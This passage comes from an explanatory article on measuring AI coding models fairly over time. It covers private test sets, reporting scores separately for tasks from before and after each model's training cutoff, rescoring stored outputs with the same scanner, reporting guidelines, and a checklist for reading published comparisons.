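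Evaluators can also keep their test data unpublished. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has started a program that tests volunteered AI models on unpublished data inside an isolated environment. Researchers who test a commercial model through an API can't isolate it this way, because they have to send every task to the provider. The guidelines warn that evaluation data can unintentionally end up in the data used to improve a model. But researchers can still withhold the correct answers and the tests that check the model's code.

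A private test becomes less useful the more often developers use it. If they keep only the changes to an agent that raise its score, they gradually fit the agent to that test, even if the underlying model never changes. Jarmak recommends recording who has had access to the test and how often they have used it.

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could examine the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified because those tasks were public. With a hidden test, readers have to trust its creators. Creators can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor see the test and publishing each version after replacing it.

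Researchers who plan a second round can delay releasing their answers and the models' outputs until that round is finished. If Belozerov and colleagues had done this, the newer models could not have learned the flaws from the first round's published results, although the original conversations would still have been public. Until the release, however, other researchers can't check the first round, and missing data was already one of the main reasons so many published studies couldn't be repeated. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and overall scores immediately, give reviewers confidential access to the rest, and announce a release date.

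### Reporting older and newer tasks separately

If a benchmark includes both older and newer tasks, researchers can split each model's results by date and report them. For *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) collected about 30,600 pieces of Java code, some with known security flaws, and recorded when each flaw appeared in the CVE list, a public register of security flaws. For each model, they call a test item "risky" if that date is on or before the model's cutoff and "clean" if it is later. They expect users to report both the score on all items and the score on the clean ones.

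The table shows results for four models on a set of recent flaws. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed flaws and false alarms lower it.

| Model | Training cutoff used | F1, all items | F1, clean items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |

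Three of the four models scored higher on the clean items, although memorization would normally make those scores lower. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four models improved, but their figures show a fall for DeepSeek-V3. They suggest that the older flaws may be harder to detect. The differences could also be due to chance, because each model judged only 200 items. If that sample resembles the full test set, only about 80 of the items were clean for Claude Sonnet 4.

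This kind of report would be more informative if it showed the risky and clean scores side by side, because the score for all items includes the clean ones, which partly hides any difference. It would also help to use the date a fix became public when that is earlier than the date of the CVE entry. A fix may be on GitHub before the flaw appears in the register, so a model could have trained on the fix for a flaw labelled "clean".

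A gap between the two scores measures contamination only if a control model shows how much of the gap comes from a difference in difficulty. The gap also has to be calculated separately for each model, because subtracting the same amount from every score would be unfair to some models. Jarmak describes a private copy of an arithmetic benchmark on which some models scored up to eight points lower than on the public version, while many leading models showed little sign of having memorized the public questions.

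### Keeping the scoring the same

If researchers keep every output, they can later rescore the old and new models' work with the same tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping complete logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and any judge model. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code.

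The network's guide recommends always using the same criteria and graders for the outputs being compared, but it allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

A container packages a program with the exact versions of the libraries and tools it needs. Szolnoki and Antal provide one for their benchmark, along with the models' stored predictions, so others can recreate the published tables without access to any commercial model. Recreating the tables takes 30 to 45 minutes on their computer, compared with 8 to 12 hours to rebuild everything from the original sources.

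Containers take up storage space, and they can't preserve a judge model that runs on a company's servers. Saving the finished container is safer than saving only the instructions for building it, because the files those instructions download may disappear. Security tools in an old container also keep their faults, so researchers should use the container to reproduce the original score, then rescore all the outputs with a current tool.

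### A worked example with two scanners

Suppose a researcher gives 100 programming tasks to an old model in 2024 and to a new one in 2026. Each model writes one program per task, and a static scanner checks the programs for security flaws. The scanner receives a major update between the two rounds. Because the researcher kept the old programs and the old scanner, it's possible to run both versions on both sets of programs. These are the invented results:

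| Share of programs flagged | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's programs | 40% | 34% |
| New model's programs | 37% | 30% |

A researcher who had only the original result and the latest one would see a fall from 40% to 30% and might credit the new model with all 10 points. The other two results make it possible to divide the fall in two ways:

- **Change the scanner first.** On the old programs, the new scanner lowers the share from 40% to 34%, a fall of 6 points. Switching to the new model's programs then lowers it to 30%, a further 4 points.
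- **Change the model first.** With the old scanner, switching to the new model's programs lowers the share from 40% to 37%, a fall of 3 points. Switching to the new scanner then lowers it to 30%, a further 7 points.

The model therefore accounts for 3 to 4 points and the scanner for 6 to 7. The order matters because the effect of each change depends on the other:

$$(30 - 34) - (37 - 40) = -1$$

The first bracket is the model's effect measured with the new scanner, and the second is its effect measured with the old one. If the two were equal, the result would be zero and the order would make no difference. Averaging the two divisions gives 3.5 points for the model and 6.5 for the scanner, but the ranges are more informative.

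This could happen if the old scanner wrongly flagged a harmless piece of code that the new one doesn't flag, and that code appeared in 6 of the old model's programs and 7 of the new model's. With the old scanner, the new model would get one more false alarm than the old model, which would hide one point of its improvement. In that case, 4 points would be the better estimate of the model's effect.

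But the 13 programs might contain a real flaw that the new scanner misses, in which case 3 points would be the better estimate. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on secure AI-generated code, warns that scanners cover some languages, frameworks and types of flaw better than others, and that a program can pass a scan and still be open to attack. The researcher can settle this by reading the programs on which the scanners disagree. This example has only 13, but real scanners may disagree in both directions, which would leave more to read.

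The model's effect is also much less certain than the scanner's. Both scanners checked the same old programs, so the 6-point difference between them doesn't come from chance differences between samples, as the 4-point difference between the models might. Treating the two models' programs as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the models' difference that runs from a 9-point rise to a 17-point fall. To detect a real 4-point difference 80% of the time, the researcher would need about 2,100 programs from each model.

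Rescoring doesn't remove contamination either. If the tasks and secure solutions to them went online before the new model's training ended, some of the 3 or 4 points may come from memorized answers.

### When the old model is no longer available

To fill in all four results, a researcher needs the old model's stored programs, the prompts that produced them and both versions of the scanner, but not the old model itself. If some of these are missing, part of the comparison may still be possible.

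| What survives from the first round | What researchers can still compare in the example |
|---|---|
| Prompts, programs and old scanner | All four results |
| Prompts and programs | Both models with the new scanner: 34% and 30% |
| Prompts, overall score and old scanner | Both models with the old scanner: 40% and 37% |
| Prompts and overall score | Only 40% and 30%, with no way to separate the model from the scanner |

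The replication of the Copilot study corresponds to the last row, because it didn't rescore the original suggestions.

Stored programs also let researchers correct some problems with the original scoring, for example by removing Markdown from around the code or by adding tests and running the programs again. For agents, researchers need the full logs too, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent found the official fix online.

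If the old model is no longer available, researchers can't run it on new tasks, so it can't serve as a control for contamination. Another model with an early training cutoff might replace it, if its scores respond similarly to changes in task difficulty. Researchers also can't measure how much the old model's answers vary between runs unless they saved several answers per task. Collecting these extra answers in the first round takes little effort compared with trying to interpret an uncertain result later.

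### What studies are expected to report

The guidelines are the work of 22 researchers, who submitted them in August 2025 and revised them until June 2026. They separate requirements from recommendations. These are the ones most relevant to comparisons across time:

| Required | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model or tool, and the settings the researchers chose | Default settings and system fingerprints |
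| Date of the study's run | Repeated runs, with a reason for the number |
| All prompts, unless confidentiality prevents it | Full logs of prompts and answers |
| Discussion of how data leakage could affect the results | An open model as a baseline, if the researchers control which models they use |
| Whether the study tested if its results hold for other models or at other times | Repeating the study later |
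| For new benchmarks, the sources of the data and when they were collected | For new benchmarks, some unpublished tasks and a canary string |

Full logs are also required in studies of how people use LLMs, if privacy allows.

The requirements help readers notice a possible problem, but researchers often need the recommended steps to measure it. A paper must discuss data leakage, for example, but doesn't have to test for it. Under the guidelines, reviewers should usually ask for only a minor revision when a paper omits a version or setting.

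Many studies fall well short of these standards. The guidelines cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, in which 82.5% had no safeguards against contamination and 64.0% reported a single run without controlling for chance. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that few of 628 studies addressed contamination or reported how much their results varied. Government advice is voluntary too. In January 2026, NIST introduced a draft guide for organizations that test language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for public comments.

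Two proposals from 2026 include dates in the evaluation data. Szolnoki and Antal store a publication date with every item in their benchmark and a cutoff for each model they audit. Jarmak's evaluation system goes further by recording in every result whether the task came before or after the model's cutoff. It warns users if the scores for the two groups differ by more than five percentage points.

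Jarmak acknowledges that the warning has appeared only in trials with replayed data, so there is no evidence yet that five points is a useful threshold. The system also groups tasks by the date the project's repository was created. A ten-year-old project can have a bug report from last week, so this would put many new tasks in the older group.

It would be better to record the task's own first public date, the model's cutoff and release dates, and the source of each date than to label a result only "clean". Published lists of cutoffs disagree, so some dates must be wrong. If the dates and sources were recorded, researchers could correct an error and recalculate the groups without checking each result from scratch.

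### Realistic settings and repeatable ones

Most people use a coding product with its default settings, so a test with those settings is the most realistic. But companies change the defaults, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's reasoning effort. Fixing the reasoning effort keeps that setting the same across tests, but the results may no longer describe what most users experienced.

If the budget allows, researchers can test a tool with both default and fixed settings. The default run shows how the product performed on that date, while the fixed run is easier to compare with later results. If they can afford only one, the choice depends on whether they want to evaluate the product or the model.

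Evaluators must also choose whether to give every model the same prompt. An identical prompt is easier to repeat, but it may suit one model better than another. Evaluators can instead adapt the prompt to each model, provided they use different tasks for this than for the final score. The network's guide suggests setting aside 70% to 80% of the tasks for this as a starting point. With only 120 tasks from the past three months, that would leave 24 to 36 for the final score, with a margin of error of plus or minus 16 to 20 percentage points. The guide notes that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so a smaller share may be enough. Evaluators could also adapt the prompts on older tasks, but they might then choose prompts that work best when the model has memorized the answer.

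### Checklist for reading a published comparison

1. **Models:** Does the study give the exact version of each model and the date of each run? If it gives only an alias, the result applies only to that date.
2. **Scoring:** Did the same tests, scanner, libraries and judges score both models' outputs? If not, look for old outputs rescored with the new tools.
3. **Task dates:** When did the tasks and their answers first become public? Compare those dates with each model's cutoff and release date.
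4. **Older and newer tasks:** Does the study report them separately, and does it use a control model to account for differences in difficulty?
5. **Chance:** Is the difference larger than the variation between identical runs, and are there enough tasks to measure it?
6. **Settings:** Did both models have the same agent software, tools and reasoning effort? If the prompts differed, did the researchers adapt them on separate tasks?
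7. **Access to answers:** Could an agent have found the solution online or in the project's version history?
8. **Outputs:** Can other researchers get the models' original outputs and score them again?
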